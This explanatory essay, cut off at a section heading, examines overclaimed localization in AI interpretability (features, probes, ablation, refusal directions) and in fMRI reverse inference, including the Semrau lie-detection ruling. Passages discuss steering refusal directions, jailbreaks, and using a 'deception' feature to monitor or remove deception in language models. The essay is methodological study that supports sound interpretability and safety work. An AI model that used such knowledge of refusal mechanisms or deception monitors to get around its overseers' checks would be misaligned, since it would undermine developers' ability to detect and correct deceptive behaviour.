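# Overclaimed localization in interpretability and its consequences for safety decisions

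## What a localization claim says and how one is tested

A localization claim is a statement that a named part of a brain or AI model carries out a named function. Examples include "The amygdala produces fear," about a structure deep in the brain, and "This feature is deception," about a pattern of activity inside a language model. Neuroscientists base such claims on brain scans, studies of patients with brain damage, and experiments that silence brain tissue in animals. In AI, the claims come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a model does by finding the internal parts responsible.

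AI developers have a practical interest in localization claims because a company that knew which part of a model produced deception could monitor that part during testing or remove it before release. The benefit depends on the claim being right and on the people who rely on it knowing how much the experiments established.

### Five claims in one sentence

"The amygdala produces fear" and "this feature is deception" look like single facts. Each packs in at least five:

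1. The part is active while the function is going on.
2. The function needs the part, and stops without it.
3. The part is enough: switching it on brings the function about.
4. The part does only this.
5. Nothing else does it.

A component can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient for it or specific to it. A radio goes silent when somebody pulls the fuse, so the radio needs the fuse. But the fuse can't play anything by itself, and the kitchen lights depend on it too.

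Whether a part does only one thing determines what an observer can conclude from seeing it active. The relevant measure is selectivity, which is how much more often the part is active when the process is present than when it is absent. If the amygdala also responds to things that aren't frightening, an active amygdala is weak evidence of fear, and inferring fear from the brain scan anyway is an example of what neuroscientists call reverse inference.

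### Neurons, layers and features

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation made up of units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight set in training, combines the results and outputs a number called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers, from the input text to the next word. Researchers understand this arithmetic exactly but still don't know why it produces the behaviour it does, as Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* pointed out in 2023. Unlike neuroscientists, they can record every neuron at once, silence any of them, and run the same input again.

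A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that researchers treat as standing for one concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the field also uses the word for the thing the pattern stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. "We found the deception feature" can therefore mean that somebody found a pattern or established what it means. Here "feature" always means the pattern. A feature label is the short description that a person or another model gives the pattern after seeing what activates it.

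Naming a single neuron is often not enough to localize a concept in a language model, because one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. In early image models, some neurons did seem to respond to one thing, such as red or a vertical edge. The leading explanation for the mixed neurons in language models has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons hold five concepts. Neuron A at 0.5 with neuron B at 0 means "dog", and A at 1 with B at 0.5 means "apple", so neither neuron has a meaning on its own. The drawback of this overlap is that "dog" and "heart" can add up to "apple" when both are active at the same time.

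Researchers disagree about whether large models work this way. Cammarata, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (positive and negative activations, taken separately) in one open model have one main function. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that come to detect related things. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to also detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons adds the name "John" for both a password-cracking tool and the Gospel writer, but its automated label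 does not mention John.

Other researchers, including Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from superposition. Even if every neuron were readable, a model would still have too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So researchers have not settled what should count as a "part" of a model in a localization claim.

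### What each method can test

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features at a time. Training looks for the smallest value of

$$\|a-\psi(\phi(a))\|^2+\lambda\|\phi(a)\|_1$$

where $a$ is the model's activity, $\phi$ turns it into features and $\psi$ turns the features back into activity. The left-hand term grows when the reconstruction is poor, and the right-hand term grows when many features are on at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Nothing in the formula refers to concepts. Many different sets of features can score about equally well, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, stress, and a successful label shows only that the description predicts when the feature is active. That is evidence for the first of the five claims, the one about activity.

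Researchers also support this claim with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a model's internal activity. One probe reads parts of speech from BERT, an early Google language model, with more than 97 percent accuracy, but BERT may make little use of that information. Joshi and colleagues note that probes of similar capacity also score well on random labels with no linguistic content, and that removing the information part-of-speech probes rely on barely changed BERT's performance.

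Ablation tests whether a function needs a component by removing or silencing it, but the result can make the component look more or less necessary than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a song region disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. The region looks more necessary than it is because sudden silencing upsets circuits downstream. The opposite error occurs in language models. When researchers ablate attention heads, the components that move information between words, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input, so a head that normally performs the function can look unnecessary.

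Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs it on a sentence about the Colosseum, copies one layer's activity from that run into the Eiffel Tower run, and checks whether the answer becomes "Rome". If it does, the copied activity was enough to change the answer. Patching can also test whether activity is necessary for a behaviour. The researcher corrupts that activity in a working run and checks whether the behaviour fails.

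Steering adds a pattern, called a direction, to the model's activity to push its behaviour one way. It also tests whether the part is enough to produce the behaviour. If adding a direction makes a model more polite, the researcher has found what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. But the direction may mix politeness with other things, and other directions may also work. Steering may even act through a route the model does not ordinarily use.

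No single experiment with any of these tools establishes that a part of a model does only one thing, or that no other part does the same thing. A researcher has to observe the part across everything else the model does to establish the first claim, and search for other parts that do the same thing to establish the second. Few studies search exhaustively, because that is possible only in very small networks.

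### Three levels of causal evidence, worked through on refusal

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association (does A go along with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?), and counterfactuals (would changing A have changed B in a particular case that has already happened?). Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply this scheme to a model's refusal of harmful requests.

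At the level of association, a researcher takes prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and tests whether the activity $h$ at some layer helps predict the outcome $y$, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. If it does, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there, because earlier layers might encode something else about the prompt, such as a violent topic, that drives both the activity and the refusal.

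To intervene, the researcher sets the activity to a chosen value, written $do(h := \tilde{h})$, changes nothing else directly, and compares the refusal rate with the ordinary rate. A difference supports the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist under a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals).

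The caution about "the" was warranted. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions in a model's activity that go with 11 categories of refusal. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, typical pairs scored 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to 0. Yet steering along these different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too often. Someone who had found just one of them and watched refusal rise and fall would have been right about the effect of steering but wrong to call that direction "the refusal direction".

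The counterfactual question is about a single event, such as what change in a model's activity would have made it refuse a jailbreak prompt that it complied with. A good answer explains that one run and doesn't support claims about other prompts. A researcher can rerun the identical prompt with one internal value altered, which nobody can do with a brain, and the rerun shows what would have happened had that value been different. But the claims people care about are usually about concepts, such as "it would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful". To support such a claim, a researcher also needs an account of which values amount to recognising harm and what stays fixed when they change. Patching changes the values but doesn't provide that account. Joshi and colleagues conclude that most counterfactual claims in the field are intervention results worded as counterfactuals.

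### Redundancy and rival explanations

A system is redundant when more than one part can do the same job. Mice preparing a movement show preparatory activity in both halves of a region at the front of the brain. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which briefly silencing one half disrupted its activity, which then quickly recovered. When both halves were silenced, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay before the movement. Either half could maintain the plan and restore the other, so the claim "the plan is in the left half" would have been false even though the left half was active and carried the plan.

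A more general problem is non-identifiability, which occurs when several incompatible explanations fit the data and pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed how bad this can get in a network small enough to search completely. They trained it to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler steps can compute this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse. To explain the network, one has to identify which method it uses and where.

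The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 different circuits (subsets of the network's neurons and connections) that reproduced its behaviour perfectly when run alone. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were computing. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where intervening had the same effect as intervening on the algorithm. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, at a total of 159 locations. The tests therefore did not identify a unique algorithm or a unique location, and choosing the simplest candidate did not narrow the options to one.

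Results from toy networks might not hold for larger models. Within the range that Méloux and colleagues could search, larger networks had more explanations, though training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small networks trained to track whether a string of digits has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were always right, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so perfect behaviour was not enough to identify even the size of the mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds structurally distinct circuits that implement identical functions in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is much larger than a toy network but much smaller than the largest commercial models.

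Some researchers reply that an explanation need not be unique. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true breakdown into parts, and would judge a breakdown by how well it helps people predict and control the model for the purpose at hand. This reply is fair when the rival explanations are interchangeable, as those in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* appear to be, but weaker when they aren't. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines the use of explanations as evidence, tested the circuits that different defensible analyses produced and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Safety decisions depend mostly on how a model will behave on new prompts, and two explanations that agree on every prompt in the test set can still disagree on those.

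### What counts as overclaiming

A claim is an overclaim when its wording goes beyond the evidence available at the time, even if it later proves true. Suppose a researcher trains a probe that reads refusal from layer 12 of a model and writes that layer 12 computes refusal. Two years later, careful interventions show that it does. The original sentence was true but still an overclaim, because the probe showed only that refusal could be read from layer 12. A claim can also fail to generalize without being an overclaim. For example, "silencing this component lowered refusal on these 500 prompts" may accurately report an effect that vanishes on the next 500.

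The distinction also means that a charge of overclaiming need not imply bad science. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of published claims with the methods behind them and attributed the gaps they found to a young field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. Specialists use verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" loosely, but everyone else, including whoever has to decide whether a model is safe to release, reads them as strong causal claims.

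## Inferring thoughts from brain activity, in newspapers and in court

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in one part of the brain are more active, extra oxygenated blood flows there, and a scanner can detect the change because oxygen alters how blood behaves in a magnetic field. A volunteer does a task in the scanner, then something else for comparison, and software looks for differences between the two sets of readings. The result is usually an activation map, a brain image with coloured patches where the difference passed a statistical threshold. Some patches pass it by chance. A genuine patch means that blood oxygen in that region changed more during one task than during the other.

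Researchers first used such maps to go from mind to brain. They asked people to read, say, and looked for the regions that responded. By the mid-2000s many were also going from brain to mind. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), complained of an "epidemic" of arguments with this structure:

1. Region Z was active in our study.
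2. In other people's studies, region Z was active when mental process X was going on.
3. So process X was going on in our study.

Inferring a mental state from brain activity is called reverse inference. One team scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region that responds to rewards, when mothers suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The team concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine. Poldrack noted that nearly every imaging paper, his own included, used similar reasoning to explain unpredicted activity.

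The argument is logically invalid unless Z is active only when X is happening. But an invalid argument can still provide good evidence, and Poldrack calculated how strong that evidence is.

### Bayes' rule and Broca's area

Poldrack began with an example about the weather. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of days, the sky is cloudy on 30 percent, and it never rains without clouds. The chance of rain on a cloudy day is then 0.2 / 0.3, or about 67 percent. Clouds are evidence of rain, since they more than triple its probability, but a third of cloudy days stay dry.

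Bayes' rule does the same calculation for brains:

$$P(X \mid Z)=\frac{P(Z \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(Z \mid X)\,P(X)+P(Z \mid \text{not }X)\,P(\text{not }X)}$$

Here $P(X \mid Z)$, the posterior, is the probability that the mental process is going on given that the region is active. $P(X)$, the prior, is the probability of the process before anybody looked at the scan. The other two quantities are how often the region is active when the process is going on and when it isn't. Dividing the first of these by the second gives the Bayes factor, which measures the region's selectivity. The rule is easier to use with odds, because the odds after the scan are the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor.

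Poldrack tried this on one of the safest-looking claims in neuroscience, that activity in Broca's area, part of the left frontal lobe, means that a person is processing language. BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, then held 3,222 experimental comparisons. He drew a cube 20 millimetres wide around a point in Broca's area and counted how many comparisons reported activity inside it:

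| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The Bayes factor is 19.1 / 8.5, or about 2.3. If language processing was as likely as not before the scan, its odds rise from 1 to 1 to 2.3 to 1, or a probability of 69 percent. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong, so activity in the brain's best-known language region was weak evidence of language processing.

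The 69 percent also depends on a generous prior. Researchers tend to use reverse inference when the task did not directly manipulate the process they want to infer, and in those cases the prior should usually be lower. In the BrainMap database, 27 percent of all comparisons involved language. Of the 365 comparisons that activated the cube, 166 (45 percent) involved language, so a comparison drawn from the database that activated Broca's area was still more likely than not to involve something other than language.

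Selectivity depends in turn on how finely one draws the region. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of other sizes and got Bayes factors from 1.7 for the largest to 4.5 for the smallest. Putting three of his values through the formula with three different priors gives these posteriors:

| Cube width | Bayes factor | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 16% | 63% | 87% |
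| 20 mm | 2.3 | 20% | 69% | 90% |
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 33% | 82% | 95% |

The prior matters more here than the brain data. A researcher who starts at 80 percent ends up confident even with the least informative region, while one who starts at 10 percent never gets above a third. Broca's area, as anatomists usually draw it, has about the same volume as a cube 28 millimetres on each side, so an author who writes only that "Broca's area was active" is relying on a region near the less informative end of the table.

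These numbers are rough. BrainMap recorded what researchers had chosen to study and managed to publish, which is not a representative sample of what brains do. Its categories were also coarse. Psychologists usually want to infer something narrower than "language", such as whether a reader is silently sounding out words. Poldrack thought good reverse inference would require a much more detailed catalogue of mental processes.

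Poldrack advised researchers to use evidence from outside the scanner to raise the prior probability that a mental process was involved. In a well-known study of moral dilemmas, researchers had inferred from brain activity that people respond emotionally to the idea of pushing somebody to their death to save several others. They had also timed the answers. People who judged such an act appropriate took longer than those who judged it inappropriate, as one would expect if they had to overcome an emotional reaction. The pattern reversed for less personal dilemmas. Poldrack considered the two kinds of evidence together stronger than the scans alone.

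### Swing voters and iPhones

The next year, reverse inference appeared in coverage of the 2008 presidential race. *This Is Your Brain on Politics* (Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues, 2007), an opinion piece in The New York Times, described brain scans of 20 swing voters, ten men and ten women, who looked at photographs and videos of the candidates. The volunteers also rated the candidates on questionnaires before and after the scan. Some of the writers were neuroscientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, and others worked for a consultancy, FKF Applied Research.

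The writers inferred feelings from activity in single brain regions. The amygdala became active when voters saw the words "Democrat", "Republican" and "independent", "indicating anxiety". People who disliked John Edwards showed activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, which the writers interpreted as disgust. Photographs of Mitt Romney also activated the amygdala, but the activity died down during his video, so the writers suggested that voters might grow more comfortable with him. They said Barack Obama and John McCain, who produced no strong response, had "work to do". Both men won their parties' nominations the following year, but the piece had made no forecast definite enough for this to prove it wrong.

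In several places the scans and the questionnaires conflicted, and the writers trusted the scans. Voters who said they disliked Hillary Clinton had active anterior cingulate cortices, which the writers linked to being torn between two actions. The writers said, "It looked as if they were battling unacknowledged impulses to like Mrs. Clinton." Fred Thompson produced activity in regions that the writers linked to empathy, and the piece suggested that he might gain on Rudy Giuliani as a result, although the voters' answers showed no such empathy. The questionnaires were the study's only independent check on how the writers interpreted the scans, so by treating mismatches as evidence of hidden feelings, they lost their means of finding out whether their interpretation was wrong.

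The Annenberg Public Policy Center, one co-author's institution, went further in describing the study. Its *Researchers peer into voters' brains* said that the team "got inside voters' brains".

Three days after the piece appeared, The Times printed a letter from 17 cognitive neuroscientists. Poldrack reproduces its text in a set of lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*. The neuroscientists wrote that no one can tell whether a person is anxious or feels connected from activity in one region alone, because many mental states engage the same region. The amygdala, for example, also responds to arousal and positive emotions. The neuroscientists also complained that the study had apparently not been peer reviewed and that the article gave too little detail for anyone to assess it. The neuroscientist Martha Farah, quoted in Bioethics Today's *Swing voters in the scanner*,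 compared scattered spots of activation to tea leaves, which are ambiguous enough to fit almost any story.

In 2011 the same newspaper published a similar argument about iPhones, *You Love Your iPhone. Literally*, by the branding consultant Martin Lindstrom. To find out whether people were addicted to their phones, Lindstrom worked with a neuromarketing firm to scan the brains of eight men and eight women aged 18 to 25 while they heard or watched a ringing, vibrating iPhone. He reported a "flurry of activation" in the insula, the same region whose activity the 2007 article had interpreted as disgust for John Edwards. Lindstrom wrote that the insula "is associated with feelings of love and compassion", and concluded that his subjects weren't addicted to their phones but loved them.

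Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied within days. They pointed out that the insula is active in as many as a third of brain imaging studies, and that in studies of decision-making it is associated more often with negative emotions than with positive ones. The longer draft that Poldrack (2011) posted as *NYT Letter to the Editor* also reminded the editors of the 2007 letter and objected that a newspaper that urges politicians to heed peer-reviewed science had published "extravagant claims" unsupported by such science.

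That one-third figure limits what Lindstrom's scans could have shown. Bayes' rule can also be written with the region's overall rate of activity underneath:

$$P(\text{love} \mid \text{insula})=\frac{P(\text{insula} \mid \text{love})\,P(\text{love})}{P(\text{insula})}$$

Suppose the insula is active every time a person feels love, so that the first term in the numerator is 1. If it is also active a third of the time in general, seeing it active can at most triple the probability of love. Someone who thought a ringtone had a 5 percent chance of inspiring love should now put the chance at 15 percent at most. Even if the true rate of activity is nearer a fifth, the peak that Poldrack's slides report from a later database, the most it could be is 25 percent. The slides also show craving as one of the states that can activate the insula, so the scans were compatible with the addiction that Lindstrom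 had ruled out.

### When reverse inference works

After these episodes, "reverse inference" became something of an insult. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) was unhappy that peer reviewers had begun writing of "the reverse inference fallacy", a phrase he said he would never use. He argued that the inference has limited power, which researchers can measure and sometimes improve. Doctors and detectives also routinely reason from effects to likely causes.

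Poldrack was responding to the psychologist Florian Hutzler, who had argued that the inference is stronger than critics thought if researchers stay within one task. The insula may respond during many mental processes, but most of them cannot happen while a person is, for example, deciding whether a string of letters is a word. Researchers should then estimate $P(X \mid Z, T)$, the probability of the process given the activity and the task $T$. A region with poor selectivity overall can be quite selective within $T$. Poldrack accepted the analysis and said that he and a colleague had made a similar point in 2004. But he objected that people rarely use reverse inference this way. They use it for new tasks, where they don't know what to expect and have no earlier data from anything similar. Both op-eds did this, since there was no collection of earlier scans of, for example, people looking at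 Mitt Romney.

The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed a different repair, which is to ask which of two named processes the activity favours instead of how probable a single process is. Suppose a region is active in 60 percent of tasks that involve disgust, 20 percent of those that involve fear and 50 percent of everything else. Its activity is nearly worthless as a general sign of disgust. But an experimenter who has good reason to think that a task evokes either disgust or fear can say, without needing a prior, that the activity favours disgust by three to one. The method depends on that assumption being right. If the task in fact evokes surprise, the calculation will still favour disgust over fear.

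Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish two uses of reverse inference that the dispute had conflated. In weak reverse inference, a researcher sees unexpected activity in a region, thinks of a process that might explain it, and designs an experiment to test that explanation. In strong reverse inference, which both op-eds used, the researcher accepts the explanation. A Bayes factor of 2.3 is ample for weak reverse inference, because the hypothesis only has to be worth testing.

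### Estimating selectivity from thousands of studies

All of these defences need figures for selectivity, which ordinary activation maps do not provide. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* explains that the standard analysis compares a task with its own control condition, so it cannot establish that a region responds specifically to the mental process the task involves. Establishing that requires pooling studies of many different processes.

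NeuroSynth, which Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and others introduced in 2011, does this automatically. It collects the coordinates of reported activity from published papers and counts the words in each text. If a paper uses "pain" more than about once per thousand words, NeuroSynth treats it as a paper about pain. For any spot in the brain, it then estimates how often papers about pain report activity there and how often other papers do. From these two rates and a default prior of 50 percent, it uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior probability for every term at every spot. The database held 5,809 papers when Poldrack made his slides and has since grown past 14,000. Poldrack and his colleagues also trained classifiers on it to judge which of two terms better fits a new brain map, and tested them on individual people whose data were not used in training.

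This is much better than just recalling that the insula is linked to disgust, but it still leaves room for overclaiming, as a dispute that Calzavarini and Cevolani recount in detail shows. In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used NeuroSynth to study the dorsal anterior cingulate, the upper part of the region that had supposedly shown voters' secret liking for Hillary Clinton. Many processes activate the dorsal anterior cingulate, but they reported that pain was the only one a researcher could reliably infer from its activity, and concluded that it was selective for pain.

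Yarkoni, who had created the tool, was among the sharpest critics. He objected that the main comparison was between pain and only three other groups of terms, so pain might be the best of a poor set of candidates. (The pair had also checked it against the database's other terms, more than 3,000 of them.) A more technical objection was that they had ranked the terms by Z-scores, which measure how sure one can be that an association exists. A weak association supported by a lot of data can have a higher Z-score than a strong one supported by a few studies.

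The prior was another problem. Pain figures in about 3.5 percent of the studies in the database and memory in about 16 percent, but NeuroSynth sets both priors to 50 percent so that users can compare terms fairly. This hides how much the frequencies affect the posterior. If a spot is twice as likely to be active when a process is present as when it is absent, the default prior gives a posterior of 67 percent for both pain and memory. The database's own frequencies give about 7 percent for pain and 28 percent for memory. Yarkoni also doubted that these frequencies match how often people feel pain or remember things in real life, which can't be determined from any database of experiments.

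### Why decoding does not show what a region does

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues in *What Decoding Can't Do* that even if a classifier could always tell from a brain scan whether a person was in pain, this would not establish that the regions it relied on produce pain. He distinguishes predictive reverse inference, which treats brain activity as a reliable sign of a mental process, from functional reverse inference, which adds that the activity is a sign because it carries out the process. Doctors track diabetes by measuring a form of haemoglobin in the blood, but this haemoglobin does not regulate blood sugar. A brain region can likewise be a marker of a process it does not carry out. If region A carries out the process and reliably activates region B, a classifier can detect the process from B just as well.

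*Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf's longer treatment, explains how classifiers come to rely on the wrong brain regions. A typical classifier weights the activity of tens of thousands of voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain, and adds up the results to decide which of two conditions a person was in. Training favors correct answers regardless of which activity produces them. If one task has people press a button with the left hand and the other with the right, the classifier can succeed by reading the motor cortex, whatever mental process the experimenter wanted to study. In one study, researchers could decode reinforcement, the brain's processing of rewards, from 30 percent of all voxels, spread over nearly every major division of the brain, but it would be odd to conclude that all these divisions have the function of processing rewards.

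Weights can mislead even more directly. If region A carries a useful signal plus noise, and region B carries only the same noise at half strength, the best way to recover the signal is to compute A − 2B. Region B then gets twice the weight of region A although it contains no information about the task, and a map of the weights would show B as the most important region. Critics reply that such cases arise only when the signal is weak compared with the noise. Weiskopf answers that researchers often don't know how weak their signal is.

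There is also a trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the stability of its maps. In one study that Weiskopf cites, researchers varied how simple the classifier's weights had to be. At one extreme, the classifier was right about 72 percent of the time, but retraining it gave a completely different map. At the other, the maps agreed moderately well, but accuracy fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing.

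Published studies nonetheless infer function from decoding without much comment. In 2013 researchers asked volunteers to choose freely between adding and subtracting, and predicted the choice with 59 percent accuracy from activity in two brain regions, four seconds before the volunteers were aware of having made it. The researchers wrote that these regions "encode freely chosen abstract intentions", but they had shown only that activity there modestly predicted what a person would later do. The same limitation applies to the probes that read parts of speech from BERT, which barely used the information, and to concluding that a model is deceiving because a feature labeled "deception" becomes active.

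Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the scan. A neuroscientist who wants to know how the brain produces pain needs the functional claim. Weiskopf accepts that a surgeon fitting a brain-computer interface may not need it. A court doesn't need it either. He points out that a reliable brain signature of deception could be useful legal evidence even if it had nothing to do with how people form the intention to lie.

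### A brain scan as evidence of honesty

A federal court in Tennessee had to rule on such a signature in 2010. Prosecutors had charged Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies arranged psychiatric care in nursing homes, with defrauding public health insurance programmes of about $3 million by billing under codes that paid more. Semrau said that the codes were confusing and that he had followed official guidance. The case therefore depended on his intent, and his lawyer asked a company called Cephos to scan his brain.

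The following account comes from the *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010) by Magistrate Judge Tu Pham of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee. Cephos advertised "independent, scientific validation that someone is telling the truth". Its founder, Steven Laken, had helped run laboratory studies in which volunteers "stole" a ring or a watch and then answered questions about it in a scanner, usually with a bonus of about $50 if their lie went undetected. The team reported that it could detect lies with 86 to 93 percent accuracy from activity in three regions on the right side of the brain. One was the anterior cingulate, but researchers had also inferred pain and mixed feelings about a politician from activity in parts of the anterior cingulate. Other groups had found that other regions predicted lying better.

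Semrau had two scans on December 30, 2009, one with questions about the billing codes and one about charges for a test of involuntary movements. Laken found that he was "not deceptive" in the first and "being deceptive" in the second. Semrau had complained that he was tired and that the questions were long, so Laken shortened them and scanned him again on the second topic two weeks later, in the evening. This time the result was "not deceptive". Laken concluded that Semrau's "brain indicates he is telling the truth" about both topics.

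To explain away the failed scan, Laken wrote that a positive result in a person who claims to be truthful "is accurate only 6% of the time". He called the passing result "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person". Peter Imrey, a biostatistician who testified for the government, said that the first claim was mathematically and scientifically wrong. Laken had based it on a score that he described as "6% specificity", but specificity normally means the share of truthful people whom a test clears. If a test cleared 6 percent of truthful people and caught every liar, then in a group of 100 liars and 100 truthful people it would flag all the liars and 94 of the truthful people. A flagged person would have about a 52 percent chance of being a liar, not 6 percent, so a failed test would mean almost nothing. Laken had confused the probability that a truthful person passes with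 the probability that a person who fails is lying, an error that applying Bayes' rule avoids.

Under cross-examination, Laken also conceded that he could vouch for Semrau's truthfulness only "overall", not on any particular question. When the prosecutor read out individual questions about the billing codes and asked whether Semrau had told the truth, Laken said he didn't know.

### Why the courts refused it

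American federal judges decide whether a jury may hear scientific testimony. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, they consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate and the standards governing its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. Pham found that fMRI lie detection did reasonably well on testing and peer review, because researchers had tested it in laboratories and published the results.

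The difficulty was that nobody knew the error rate for people accused of real crimes, whatever it was in the laboratory. The District Court listed the differences between the two settings at length. Laboratory volunteers risked losing $50, while Semrau risked prison. They had "lied" about something trivial minutes earlier, whereas his alleged fraud was six to eight years old. In every study the researchers had told people when to lie, so the scans might have shown obedience rather than deceit. The study behind the method had covered healthy adults aged 18 to 50, and Laken agreed that no one knew how well the technique worked at Semrau's age, 63. Thirteen studies had appeared between 2001 and 2008, the largest with 31 subjects, and only three had tried to tell truth from lies in individual people.

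There were no agreed standards for real cases, and Pham thought Laken had broken his own standards by scanning Semrau again after a failed test. None of the published studies had retested anyone. Pham wondered whether a fourth scan would have found Semrau deceptive again.

The most damaging evidence on scientific acceptance came from Laken's own collaborators. Three of them, including two scientific advisers to Cephos, had written in 2008 that fMRI "is currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection". The company's website claimed more than the papers, which had been properly cautious.

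Pham also recommended excluding the scans under Rule 403, which lets a judge keep out evidence whose risk of prejudicing a jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. He relied on earlier rulings about the polygraph. The defence had arranged the scans without telling the prosecution, which had no chance to propose questions or watch. Laken testified that unfavourable results would never have been released. A defendant who can hide a failed test risks nothing by taking it, so passing is weak evidence of honesty. Yet the trial depended on the defendant's honesty, and a jury might give great weight to an expert who testified that science had confirmed it.

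The jury never heard about the scans and convicted Semrau on three counts of health care fraud. In September 2012 the federal appeals court for the region unanimously upheld the exclusion on both grounds, as Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) reported. The legal commentary *More on Semrau* (2012) calls it encouraging that the appeal judges recognized that a single accuracy figure is not enough to describe such a test. One needs to know how often it misses liars and, separately, how often it accuses honest people. In August 2012 a Maryland judge had refused to admit fMRI lie detection in a murder trial because scientists did not generally accept it, according to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*.

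None of these courts ruled that brain scans cannot detect lies. Pham suggested that the technique might become admissible after more testing, even if no one could ever measure its real-world error rate exactly. The appeal judges wrote, in a passage that the law blog Day on Torts reprinted, that the balance might change as the science advances. But the side that wanted to use the scans had to show that they worked, so the gaps in the research counted against it.

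### A conviction in Pune

An Indian court had been much more receptive two years earlier. In June 2008 a judge in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé with arsenic and sentenced her to life in prison. The evidence included a Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature test, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Investigators read out first-person statements about the crime, mixed with neutral ones, while Sharma sat in silence. Software then searched the recordings for patterns that its developer interpreted as signs that a person was remembering doing something rather than hearing about it. The judge accepted the result as evidence that she had "experiential knowledge" of the murder.

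The scan was not the only evidence against Sharma, but the inference from it was at least as ambitious as anything Cephos had proposed. It required that remembering one's own act produce a pattern of brain activity that does not also appear when an innocent suspect hears an accusation she has been picturing for months. A court applying the American test would have asked how often the software confuses these two cases.

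India's Supreme Court restricted such tests in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* in May 2010, the same month as the hearing in Tennessee. It held that the state may not force anyone to take a brain-signal test, a polygraph or a "truth drug", and that even a volunteer's results are not admissible by themselves. Its main grounds, the right against self-incrimination and personal liberty, would apply equally to an error-free test.

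## The dead salmon scan and the persuasive power of brain maps

The arguments over swing voters and iPhones were mostly about what activity in the amygdala or the insula means, and both sides assumed the activity was there. Whether the activity was real depends on how researchers turn scanner readings into coloured patches. From 2009 onwards, a series of checks found faults in that process.

### From scanner readings to coloured patches

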